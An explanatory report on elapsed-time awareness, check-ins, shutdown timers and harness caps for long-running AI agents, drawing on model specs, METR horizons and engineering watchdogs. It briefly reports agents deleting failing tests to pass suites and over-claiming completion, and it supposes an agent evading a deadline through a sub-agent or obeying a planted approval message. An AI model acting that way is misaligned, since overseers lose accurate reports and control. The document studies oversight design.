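# Elapsed time awareness and time-triggered check-ins for long-running AI agents

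## How agents keep time and report to people

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, in a loop to pursue a task. Most agents used to work for a few minutes while the person who set the task watched. Many now work for hours or days on a single instruction, and nobody follows the individual steps. The agent and the software around it therefore have to track the time passed and the money spent. Someone also has to choose when the agent should pause, report, or hand a decision to a person.

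A *run* is one stretch of such work on one task, from the instruction to the final stop. The *overseer* is the person who receives the agent's reports and can redirect or stop it. A *check-in* is a point at which the agent reports to the overseer, whether or not it waits for an answer. A *time-triggered* check-in is due once a set time has passed, whatever the agent is doing.

### The model and its harness

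A language model takes in a sequence of *tokens* (pieces of text, often parts of words) and produces more tokens one at a time. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own, so the software around it, the *harness*, does that. The harness sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools. When the model writes a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text, and calls the model again. Each pass through this loop is a *step*. The run ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the harness stops calling it.

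The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes three meanings of a "long-running" agent: a model that can reason through many dependent steps, a process that runs for hours or days, and an agent whose memory outlives any single task. Timekeeping is mostly a problem for long-running processes, in which the harness may call the model thousands of times.

A process of that length outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Harnesses therefore split the work into sessions, and each new session starts with only what the harness loads into it. Osmani describes a very simple harness of this type, the "Ralph loop". This short script picks the next unfinished item from a task list, builds a prompt, calls the agent, runs the tests, adds a line to a progress file, updates the list and starts over. The plan and the history are stored on disk.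 The run's start time must be stored there too, because a session that opens at 3 a.m. otherwise contains no record that the run began at 10 p.m.

### Why a model has no clock

Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". It has two kinds of information about time: how long tasks usually take people, which it learns from training data, and the current time, if the prompt includes a timestamp. It has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it generates text. It can't work these out by counting tokens, because the same text can take different amounts of time to generate. Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which take about 4 seconds on a data-center GPU, 8 seconds through an online service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer's machine. Some providers also sell the same model at several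 speeds.

Tools widen the gap. While a tool runs, the harness waits and the model computes nothing. The tool's output then appears directly after the model's request. A build (the conversion of source code into a working program) that took ten minutes can leave exactly the same text as one that took ten seconds, unless the build tool prints its duration.

The model can still learn the time in other ways. The harness can attach a timestamp to each message, and tool output often contains times, in log lines or test reports. The model can also check a clock, which takes a one-word command on most computers. These readings don't update, so a timestamp at the top of the prompt that reads 10 p.m. will still read 10 p.m. five hours later. To know how long a run has lasted, an agent has to subtract an earlier reading from a current one, so the earlier reading must be kept in its context or on disk.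 Garikaparthi calls timestamps, step counts, token counts and timeouts "ad hoc substitutes" for a continuous sense of time.

### Time, steps, tokens and money

Suppose that at 10 p.m. an engineer tells an agent to migrate a codebase to a new framework by 6 a.m., gives it $200 to spend, and goes to bed. The run has two budgets, eight hours of *wall-clock time* (time as an outside clock measures it) and $200. The model works directly with tokens, not time or money, and the harness counts steps. People often use one of these four quantities as a proxy for another, which does little harm over a short, steady stretch of work but can cause serious errors over a whole night.

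Ten minutes of the migration can differ greatly depending on what happens in them. The rough figures below use Garikaparthi's data-center speed of 200 tokens in 4 seconds and a headline price of less than $6 an hour. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the newsletter Latent.Space (2026), gave that price in September for OpenAI's model of the same name. A sub-agent is another copy of the agent that works on part of the task.

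| What fills the ten minutes | Steps | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a build | 1 | about 200 | about 1 cent |
| Waiting for the overseer's answer | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| One unbroken stretch of reasoning | 1 | about 30,000 | up to $1 |
| Ten sub-agents writing in parallel | about 100, at one a minute each | about 300,000 | up to $10 |

A step limit would count the build and the stretch of reasoning equally, even though one takes a hundred times as long as the other. A token limit would not count the build at all.

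At $6 an hour, $200 buys about 33 hours of one agent's work. A single agent that never paused would cost at most $48 by morning, so it would reach the deadline before it ran out of money. Ten sub-agents would use up the $200 by about 1:20 a.m., more than four and a half hours before the deadline. But if the codebase takes 20 minutes to build and the migration needs 24 builds one after another, the builds alone fill the eight hours, and most of the money is still there at 6 a.m. An agent that watches only one of its two budgets can overrun the other without any sign of trouble. Osmani warns that without budgets and a hard cap on tool spending, an agent can use up a week's allowance in an afternoon.

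### Five ways to break a run

Five different things can break the overnight run before its natural end, and only some of them require the agent to know the time.

The engineer might ask for a report every two hours, which is a time-triggered check-in. If the harness runs the timer, it sends the agent a message at midnight requesting a report, and the agent needs no clock. If the agent has only the instruction, it has to check a clock often enough to notice that midnight has come, and it can't check while a tool is running. A build that runs from 1:50 to 2:30 delays the 2 a.m. report by half an hour. Engineers of other systems had this problem long ago and put the timer outside the process, using heartbeats and watchdog timers.

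An *event-triggered* check-in happens when the agent or the harness detects a condition, such as the agent being about to delete the old database, the same test failing for the fifth time, or spending passing $100. The harness is better placed to detect the spending threshold because it can add up the charges for every call, including those of sub-agents that the main agent does not monitor. An event-triggered check-in needs a clock only if the condition includes a duration, such as forty minutes without a newly passing test.

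An agent asks a question when it finds a gap in its instructions. For example, the old code may contain a module that nothing seems to use, and the engineer never said whether to migrate it or drop it. If the agent should not make that choice alone, it hands the decision to the overseer, which is called *escalation*. The agent can ask without a clock, but what it should do next depends on the time. An answer may arrive within minutes at 10:05 p.m., but at 3 a.m. the engineer is asleep, and an agent that stops to wait will probably lose the rest of the night. Osmani notes that newer systems let an agent pause for approval with its working state intact and use no computing power while it waits. The pause costs no money, but it still uses up time before the deadline. An agent that knows the hour could put the question in a list for the morning, leave the module alone, and carry on with the other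 work.

People can also interrupt the agent. For example, an engineer might wake at 4 a.m., read the log, and either type a correction or stop the run. The agent needs no sense of time for this, but the harness must be able to deliver the message or halt the work, and the log must be clear enough for a tired person to follow.

Last, the harness can impose a hard stop at 6 a.m. or at $200, whichever comes first, by making no further calls to the model. This works even when the agent has lost track of the time or misread its instructions, so it is the only one of the five that guarantees a limit with nobody awake. But it can interrupt an edit and leave the codebase half in one framework and half in the other. If the agent learns at 5:40 that twenty minutes remain, it can finish the file it is on, save the work and write a summary. A *shutdown timer* is a stricter version that requires the agent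 to stop when the time is up and lets it act again only after a person renews its permission.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure relevant to whether an agent could do the migration is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon is given in hours, and many readers mistake it for the length of time that an agent can work alone.

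METR obtains it as follows. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take; where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a)),

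where *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted separately for each model. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the point where b · log t equals *a*. The model's own running time appears nowhere in the formula.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the horizon measure, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a skilled person several working days.

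An agent would not necessarily run for days on such a task. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. If an agent is five times faster, a task that takes a person 20 hours takes it four. A run can also last longer than a time horizon might suggest. Osmani cites Anthropic's announcement, in the fall of 2025, that a Claude Sonnet model had coded autonomously for more than 30 hours. That December, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The two figures are compatible because the first is the wall-clock length of a run and the second is a level of difficulty. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50%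 success rate.

The figure is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Few long tasks have measured human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set a week after that note, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal notes that most human times in the November set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those times could shift an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way.

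Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Time horizons don't carry over to other types of work either. The January note puts horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

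The engineer with the codebase can use the horizon to roughly estimate the odds of success. If the migration would take a skilled newcomer to the code about as long as the model's horizon, and if it resembles METR's tasks, the model has roughly an even chance of getting it right, and might finish before 6 a.m. The horizon is much less informative about the nights when the agent fails. METR's speed comparison covers only the tasks that agents complete, and a stuck agent may keep going until the time or money runs out.

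## The rules developers have written for pausing and reporting

Several AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, call these documents "model specs" and note that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models apply to an agent that keeps working while its overseer sleeps. OpenAI added a time limit to its rules in 2025, while Anthropic mostly lets the model decide when to stop.

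### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working for a client under a written scope of work. In the October 27 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) put the main rule under the heading "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". The rule had "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor developers could override it.

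A *scope of autonomy* is the agreed limits on what an agent may do, use and spend before it must ask again. OpenAI wanted each scope to define which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. Side effects include using up the user's time and money, which OpenAI pointed out can happen even when the agent is only generating tokens.

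A product's design can set the scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has turned on automatic code changes and asks for a fix to a memory leak, so the assistant edits the code without asking. The agent and the user can also negotiate a scope. In another example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes terms, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations, and states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. Agreeing on these terms at the start can avoid several questions later.

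After that, the agent must keep to the scope, even if a step outside it seems in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish within the limits, or if wider limits would give a much better result, it must tell the user and ask for approval. Only the original user or developer can give that approval. Read literally, this means a colleague awake in another time zone could not extend the deadline of an overnight run.

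Every scope also had to include a shutdown timer, which a person renews by confirming a new scope. OpenAI did not set a length for the timer or explain how to choose one. The London example has a 24-hour limit, but the memory-leak example shows no limit, so the timer there would have to be part of the product. OpenAI also did not require any report before the timer runs out. An agent with a one-week timer could work for a week without reporting and still comply, if nothing required it to pause.

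The rule also covers delegated work. OpenAI prohibits a list of high-risk activities, including hacking, deception and starting sub-agents, unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorizes them. An agent that delegates must ensure that its sub-agents, and any sub-agents they start, work within the same scope and obey later changes, including requests to stop.

OpenAI also warned against scopes that are too narrow, because a user who is asked to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of approving everything. OpenAI cited no evidence that this happens, but experiments on overseers can test it.

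### A scope for the overnight run

OpenAI suggested recording each scope in a partly structured format and gave the example of a record called ScopeOfAutonomy, with five fields. For the overnight migration, the engineer could fill in the record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | File editor, build tool, test runner, version control, database client, up to ten sub-agents |
| latest_time | June 10, 6:00 a.m., New York time |
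| max_cost | $200 for the main agent and all sub-agents together |
| tool_constraints | Save code to a separate branch only; use the test copy of the database only |
| additional_details | Report every two hours. If a module seems unused, leave it alone and list it for the morning. |

The harness can compare latest_time with a clock and max_cost with the charges so far, without using any details of the migration. The record has no field for the interval between reports, so the instruction to report every two hours goes in the free text, and no timer triggers those reports unless the engineer also sets one in the harness.

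The word "together" in the cost entry matters because a cost limit has to be a shared total. If the harness gave each of ten sub-agents its own $200 limit, and each spent $6 an hour, they would spend $480 in total by morning without any of them coming near its limit. The time limit is easier to pass on to sub-agents because 6 a.m. is the same moment for all of them.

The 2025 rule requires the agent to stop acting at 6:00, but it does not specify whether a process the agent has already started may finish. If a twenty-minute build starts at 5:50, the engineer would have to decide whether the harness should kill it.

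In a separate section on side effects, the 2025 Spec says that before an irreversible step, the agent should prepare in case its plan fails or someone shuts it down partway through. OpenAI suggested backing up the current state, doing a dry run, and recording what the agent has done and how to reverse it. During the migration, the agent could save its work each time a file passes its tests, so that if it were stopped at 6 a.m., it would lose little more than its work on the current file.

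### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. The release notes for August 18, 2026 list changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. They mention no change to the scope of autonomy, but refer to "a few other small changes".

A much larger rewrite followed on October 29. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

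In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved the section on side effects from root level to user level. Users can now explicitly override it, for example by telling the agent to skip backups. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

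Mowshowitz describes two additions that matter for an agent with a time limit. A new section requires GPT to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and a new note forbids it from getting around a restriction by delegating. An agent that handed its unfinished work to a fresh sub-agent at 5:59 would violate that note. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, but his judgment covers the whole document and does not establish that OpenAI kept the mandatory timer or the five-field record. Both are best read as OpenAI's position in October 2025.

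### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. It warns that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid this delay, such as sending a question to a person or making a choice that is easy to reverse, and keep working in the meantime. Potentially destructive actions call for more caution, and a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

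Under this guidance, the agent could save its 3 a.m. question about the unused module for the morning and keep working. If the next step were to delete the old production database, the agent should wait for an answer, even if that left it idle for the rest of the night.

Askell and colleagues also explain why they generally prefer judgment to rules. They grant that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic would rather treat Claude like an experienced professional who understands the reasons behind a rule and could have worked out the rule independently.

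The constitution also argues that training a model on even a narrow behavior can change its wider understanding of what kind of entity it is. For example, a model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. The same worry could apply to check-ins. A model trained to stop and ask every thirty minutes, whatever it was doing, might learn that asking protects it from blame and start asking needlessly in other situations. The constitution doesn't test this, and the effect would matter less if the harness ran the timer and the model needed no training to obey it.

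### Fixed timers and judgment compared

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that detailed rules make a model's behavior more predictable, because a model rarely has full information about the user's situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. It adds that ambiguity becomes a more serious problem as models become more capable and act more on their own.

Askell and colleagues name three situations in which rules make the most sense: when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, and when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. An unattended run can involve all three. A failed migration can destroy data, a model without a clock may wrongly estimate how long it has been stuck, and an agent that reads web pages may find a planted message that the engineer has approved another day of work. A time limit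 in the harness still applies in each case if the model cannot change it. It also requires less of the model than judgment does, because the model doesn't have to track the time.

But a timer can cut off a migration that needed only ten more minutes, and it does nothing to stop an agent from deleting the wrong database at 10:05 p.m. Only a pause before the deletion would help there, which requires the model or the harness to recognize that the action is dangerous. An overnight run therefore needs both a timer to limit how long it can go wrong and good judgment to prevent particular mistakes.

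The two companies' texts combine rules and judgment to some extent. OpenAI's scope includes conditions for pausing, and an agent often has to use judgment to recognize when they apply. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that trust will increasingly depend on skills and dispositions that explicit rules may not fully capture, and it listed respect for scopes of autonomy among them. Anthropic limits Claude's judgment by asking it not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example when an authorized person tells it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident that it is right. Mowshowitz still sees a contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October rewrite may have widened it.

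### Microsoft's draft and public rules

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's report that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the code would leave the migration unfinished at 6 a.m. instead of looking for a way to continue. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

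Governments have also written rules on stopping and review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so it would probably not apply to an ordinary code migration. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a migration, a safe state would mean code that still runs. The article also requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it sets no interval for human checks.

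Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organizations define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. These check-ins are triggered by events, so an organization that wants a report every two hours has to choose that interval itself.

### Written rules and actual behavior

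A published rule is good evidence of what a developer wants but weak evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI says the Spec is partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of its current models. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution.

OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it. Training also can't cover every situation users create. A model can also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason and then behave differently in a new setting. For example, an agent might learn to stop on time in one-hour exercises because the tasks always end at one hour, and then run past its limit on an eight-hour job.

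OpenAI has measured part of the gap. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec. Each prompt was a short conversation, with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The two newest models in the test, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 84% and 87%.

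Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations occur in real use. The scores also provide very little evidence about shutdown timers. The prompts cover only text interactions (OpenAI tests agentic behavior internally), and the published results include no separate figure for the scope of autonomy. A short conversation can test whether a model proposes a time limit before it books a trip to London, but not whether an agent stops at 6 a.m. after thousands of steps. If the harness is supposed to enforce that limit, someone has to test the harness as well as the model.

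## Timers and heartbeats in engineering practice

Long before AI agents existed, engineers built several devices to supervise machines they could not see. If an expected signal does not arrive in time, the device automatically triggers a response, such as a restart or an emergency stop. Developers of agent harnesses now use the same devices and face the same weaknesses.

### Watchdogs, heartbeats, leases and vigilance devices

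A *watchdog timer* is a countdown that runs outside the process it monitors. In a pump controller, for example, it may be a small circuit with its own oscillator. The program sets the countdown to two seconds and resets it on every pass through its main loop. If the program gets stuck, the resets stop, the countdown reaches zero, and the circuit restarts the processor. The timer has to be separate because a stuck program can't run the code that would detect the problem. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, since a program caught in a tight loop may send resets constantly.

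A *heartbeat* does a similar job between separate machines. A server might send a short message every ten seconds to a monitor, which declares the server dead after thirty seconds of silence. The timeout is longer than the interval because networks delay and lose messages. No timeout is right in every case, because the monitor cannot distinguish a dead server from a slow one. A shorter timeout detects failures sooner but also causes the monitor to declare more slow servers dead.

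A *lease* is a permission that expires unless the holder renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases for shared file systems in 1989. If the holder crashes, the permission expires without anyone having to contact it. OpenAI's shutdown timer is in effect a lease on the permission to act. The danger is that a holder stalls, resumes after the lease has expired, and keeps acting as if it still had permission. A language model is especially prone to this, since a forty-minute build can pass between two of its tokens. The safest remedy is to have the resource check the lease. If an agent's lease on a database expires at 6 a.m., the database refuses any later write, even if the agent's estimate of the time is wrong.

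A train's *vigilance device* monitors the driver. On German locomotives, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights, a buzzer sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on 2.5 seconds after that. Older "dead man's" pedals needed only steady pressure. In 2003 a train overturned near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack, and seven people died. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of the driver's legs had kept the pedal down. An incapacitated driver is much less likely to release and press a pedal repeatedly by accident, although an inattentive driver can still learn to do it out of habit.

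### Voyager's command loss timer

The two Voyager spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1977, each carry a timer that measures the time since the last command from Earth. The project's *Voyager 30 Year Plan*, last updated in September 1997, describes how it worked at the time. Every command the spacecraft received restarted a six-week countdown. If the countdown reached zero, the onboard computer treated this as a failure of the spacecraft's receiving equipment and switched between redundant parts, trying different combinations until a valid command arrived. It then kept the combination that had worked.

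If no command arrived, the response went further in stages:

| Time since the last command | What the spacecraft does |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Begins switching between redundant receiving parts |
| 8 weeks at the earliest | Cancels future attitude maneuvers, some of which depend on updates from Earth |
| About 29 and a half weeks | Turns off the scan platform and sets up its instruments for the long-term backup mission |

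By the last stage, the search routine has failed four times and the software has permanently disabled it. The spacecraft then follows a stored program called the Backup Mission Load. It keeps its antenna pointed at Earth and keeps sending basic measurements of fields, particles and waves, although it can no longer receive signals from Earth. TheLogBook.com's *backup mission load* traces the first such program on Voyager 2 to the failure of a radio receiver in 1978.

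The timer has to be on board because the link to Earth may fail. Even with a working link, help would come slowly. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* puts the travel time of a command to Voyager 1 at 22.5 hours, so engineers wait 45 hours to learn what it did. A timer "outside the process" therefore has to be outside whatever might break, which for Voyager means on the spacecraft, billions of miles from its overseers.

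The plan also describes how the onboard computer responds to certain errors. Normally the computer stops its program, enters a known quiet state and waits for instructions. During the backup mission it restarts the program instead, because no instructions can arrive. An overnight agent must likewise choose between waiting and continuing when it has a question and the engineer may be asleep.

Voyager was designed to keep working when it stopped hearing from Earth, because its designers took silence as a sign of broken hardware and a probe that stopped pointing its antenna at Earth would be lost. Under OpenAI's 2025 shutdown timer rule, an agent loses permission to act when its overseer goes silent. Stopping is the better default for software that can alter a company's data, because an idle agent usually does less harm than a spacecraft drifting out of contact.

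### What a false alarm costs

Voyager 2's receiver trouble in 1978 began with a false alarm. According to histories of the mission, controllers were busy with a problem on Voyager 1 and went about a week without sending Voyager 2 a command. The timer, which was shorter then, expired and switched Voyager 2 to its backup receiver, which turned out to be faulty. When the spacecraft later switched back, the main receiver soon failed permanently. The project has since used longer settings of four weeks until the winter of 1995–96 and six weeks after that. A longer timer makes it less likely that a lapse by controllers will trigger a false alarm, but it also delays the response to a real failure.

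Other protective systems have similar drawbacks. In October 2024, Voyager 1's fault protection shut off its main transmitter. According to ZME Science's *Voyager 1 forced to turn to vintage transmitter to call home*, engineers had to search the incoming data for the faint signal of a backup transmitter. They found it on October 22 and had confirmed the spacecraft's condition by October 24. They left the main transmitter off until they could find out what had triggered the fault protection.

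A badly set watchdog could ruin the overnight migration from the earlier example even if the agent worked correctly. Suppose the harness restarts the agent after 15 minutes without output, and the codebase takes 20 minutes to build and prints nothing until it finishes. The watchdog would kill every build five minutes before the end. The restarted agent would try again, and by 6 a.m. the engineer would have paid for about thirty failed builds. A separate, longer time limit for builds would prevent this, as would a build tool that prints its progress.

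False alarms do less harm when the response is easy to reverse. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause an agent's session and let the user resume the work if the alarm was false. This works well in the afternoon, when an engineer is available to respond, but a false alarm at 2 a.m. could still set the work back four hours.

### Aircraft position reports after MH370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on March 8, 2014, with 239 people on board, and vanished from controllers' screens at about 1:21 a.m. According to Malaysia's official investigation, the aircraft's data link normally sent a report every half hour. The last one arrived at 1:07, and the missing 1:37 report did not set off a search. At about 2 a.m. the airline told controllers that the aircraft was over Cambodia. The airline did not make clear until 3:30 that its tracking display was only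 projecting the planned route forward. Controllers activated the rescue coordination center at 5:30, more than four hours after the aircraft disappeared.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, responded in November 2015 by amending Annex 6, its standards for operating aircraft. Since November 2018, airlines have had to track large passenger aircraft over oceans with automated position reports at least every 15 minutes, wherever air traffic control receives positions less often. The requirement covers aircraft with more than 19 seats and a maximum takeoff mass above 45,500 kilograms. ICAO recommends the same interval in other areas and for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms. Airlines must also keep the data so that searchers can establish an aircraft's last known position.

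The interval limits how far an aircraft can travel between reports. At 900 kilometers an hour, it covers 225 kilometers in 15 minutes. If it disappears just before a report is due, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 160,000 square kilometers. Half-hourly reports would make that circle four times as large, because the area grows with the square of the interval. A software agent's errors can also grow faster than the time between reports, for example when each new file depends on an earlier mistake.

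ICAO later added a stricter standard for aircraft in distress. New aircraft above 27,000 kilograms must automatically transmit information about their position at least once a minute when they detect trouble, such as an extreme attitude or a loss of thrust in all engines. An aircraft covers 15 kilometers in one minute, so the area to search is a circle of only about 700 square kilometers. The standards combine a slow routine interval with a fast one that starts when the aircraft detects trouble. The engineer could do the same by asking for a report every two hours, or every ten minutes once tests that used to pass begin to fail.

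### Signals that hide a failure

MH370 sent a form of heartbeat after it vanished. When a satellite ground station had received nothing from the aircraft's terminal for an hour, it sent an automatic query, and the terminal kept responding. The terminal's last transmission came at 8:19 a.m., almost seven hours after the aircraft disappeared from controllers' screens. The signals showed that the terminal had power but did not include its position, so investigators could only estimate the route from the signals' timing and frequency.

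A backup system can hide a failure in the same way. In 1991 the equipment that supplied power to a telephone hub in Manhattan tripped during a routine switch to generators. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) describes how batteries then kept the output at a steady 48 volts for more than six hours. When they ran out at 4:40 p.m., controllers for New York's airports lost radar feeds and radios, and airlines canceled or delayed 1,174 flights. The voltage had looked normal until then, but a measurement of the charge left in the batteries would have revealed the problem.

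The main limit of a heartbeat is that it shows a process is alive but not that it is doing the right thing. An agent that rewrites the same file all night still produces steps, tokens and log entries. To detect this, the harness needs a measure that changes only when the task advances, such as the number of migrated files that pass their tests. The agent's own opinion is a poor substitute. Osmani notes that models asked whether they have finished say yes more often than they should, and recommends a separate evaluator. Even a count of failing tests can mislead, because agents commonly delete failing tests to make the suite pass. According to Osmani, Anthropic's harness prompt forbids this, and a harness can also check that the total number of tests has not fallen.

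An alarm also needs to trigger an action reliably. On November 13, 2026, a fault in automatic dosing equipment put too much chlorine into a hotel swimming pool in Brühl, Germany. Howard (2026) writes in *Chlorine Does Not Wait for Outlook* that guests were injured because a chemical warning failed to reach an email inbox. In the overnight run, an email sent at 3 a.m. would not prompt action even if it arrived, because the engineer is asleep. A serious alarm should therefore pause the run as well as send a message.

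### Caps and saved state in agent harnesses

A harness enforces a hard stop by checking its totals for time, steps and spending before every call to the model. It can also use what Osmani calls a circuit breaker, which cuts off a tool or the whole run when a condition such as repeated failure occurs.

How firm a cap is depends on how the harness enforces it. A harness that checks the clock only between steps can't interrupt a tool that hangs, so each tool call needs its own timeout. Spending caps can also fail when several agents work at once. Suppose the cap is $200, the run has spent $199, and ten sub-agents each begin a call that will cost $1. Every call passes the check, and the run ends at $209. To stay within the cap, the harness has to set aside the maximum cost of each call before starting it.

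The totals must also survive a restart. If the harness keeps them only in memory and crashes, it may start again with a spending total of zero and allow another $200. Timers can be lost in the same way. According to *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's guide to building agents on its platform, the platform removes an agent from memory after about two minutes without activity. Ordinary timers in the agent's program disappear with it, so a two-hour report timer set this way would never go off. Schedules stored in the agent's database survive, and the platform wakes the agent when one is due. In Cloudflare's example, a project-management agent wakes every 30 minutes to update task statuses and every day at 9 a.m. to check deadlines.

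Scheduled wake-ups let an agent wait without running. An agent that starts a 20-minute build can save the build's ID and shut down. It then wakes when the build service sends a message, or on a schedule to check the build. In Cloudflare's example, an agent checks a video-processing job after one minute, then waits a minute longer before each later check, up to ten minutes.

For work that must continue without a break, Cloudflare's platform offers a heartbeat that resets the inactivity timer and keeps the agent in memory. Cloudflare recommends it for work that lasts minutes, not hours. Like other heartbeats, it would also keep running during a call that had hung without producing an error.

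Saved work limits the damage from a crash or a false alarm. In Osmani's example, an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and fails on the next one has to start over if it has no saved checkpoint. Osmani advises saving after every fixed number of items, since saving at every step is excessive and saving only at the end is useless. Cloudflare's agents can also store a note about what they were waiting for and what to do if it succeeds or fails. Cloudflare suggests that an agent waking more than a few minutes after a chat response broke off may keep the partial answer but not continue automatically, because an old reply could surprise the user.

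### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers and can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, uses "heartbeat" differently. Its documentation describes a scheduled wake-up call for the agent. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login, the harness sends the model a message with instructions to read and follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model should reply HEARTBEAT_OK. Each of these turns has a time limit of at most ten minutes, unless the user sets a different one.

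By default, an OpenClaw agent wakes up and may do some work, but OpenClaw sends the result to nobody. A user can route the results to a chat app, but OpenClaw still drops the "OK" replies unless the user changes another setting. Silence can therefore mean that all is well, that the agent has crashed, or that the computer is off. To get a heartbeat in the engineering sense, the overseer would have to turn on the "OK" replies and notice when one was missing.

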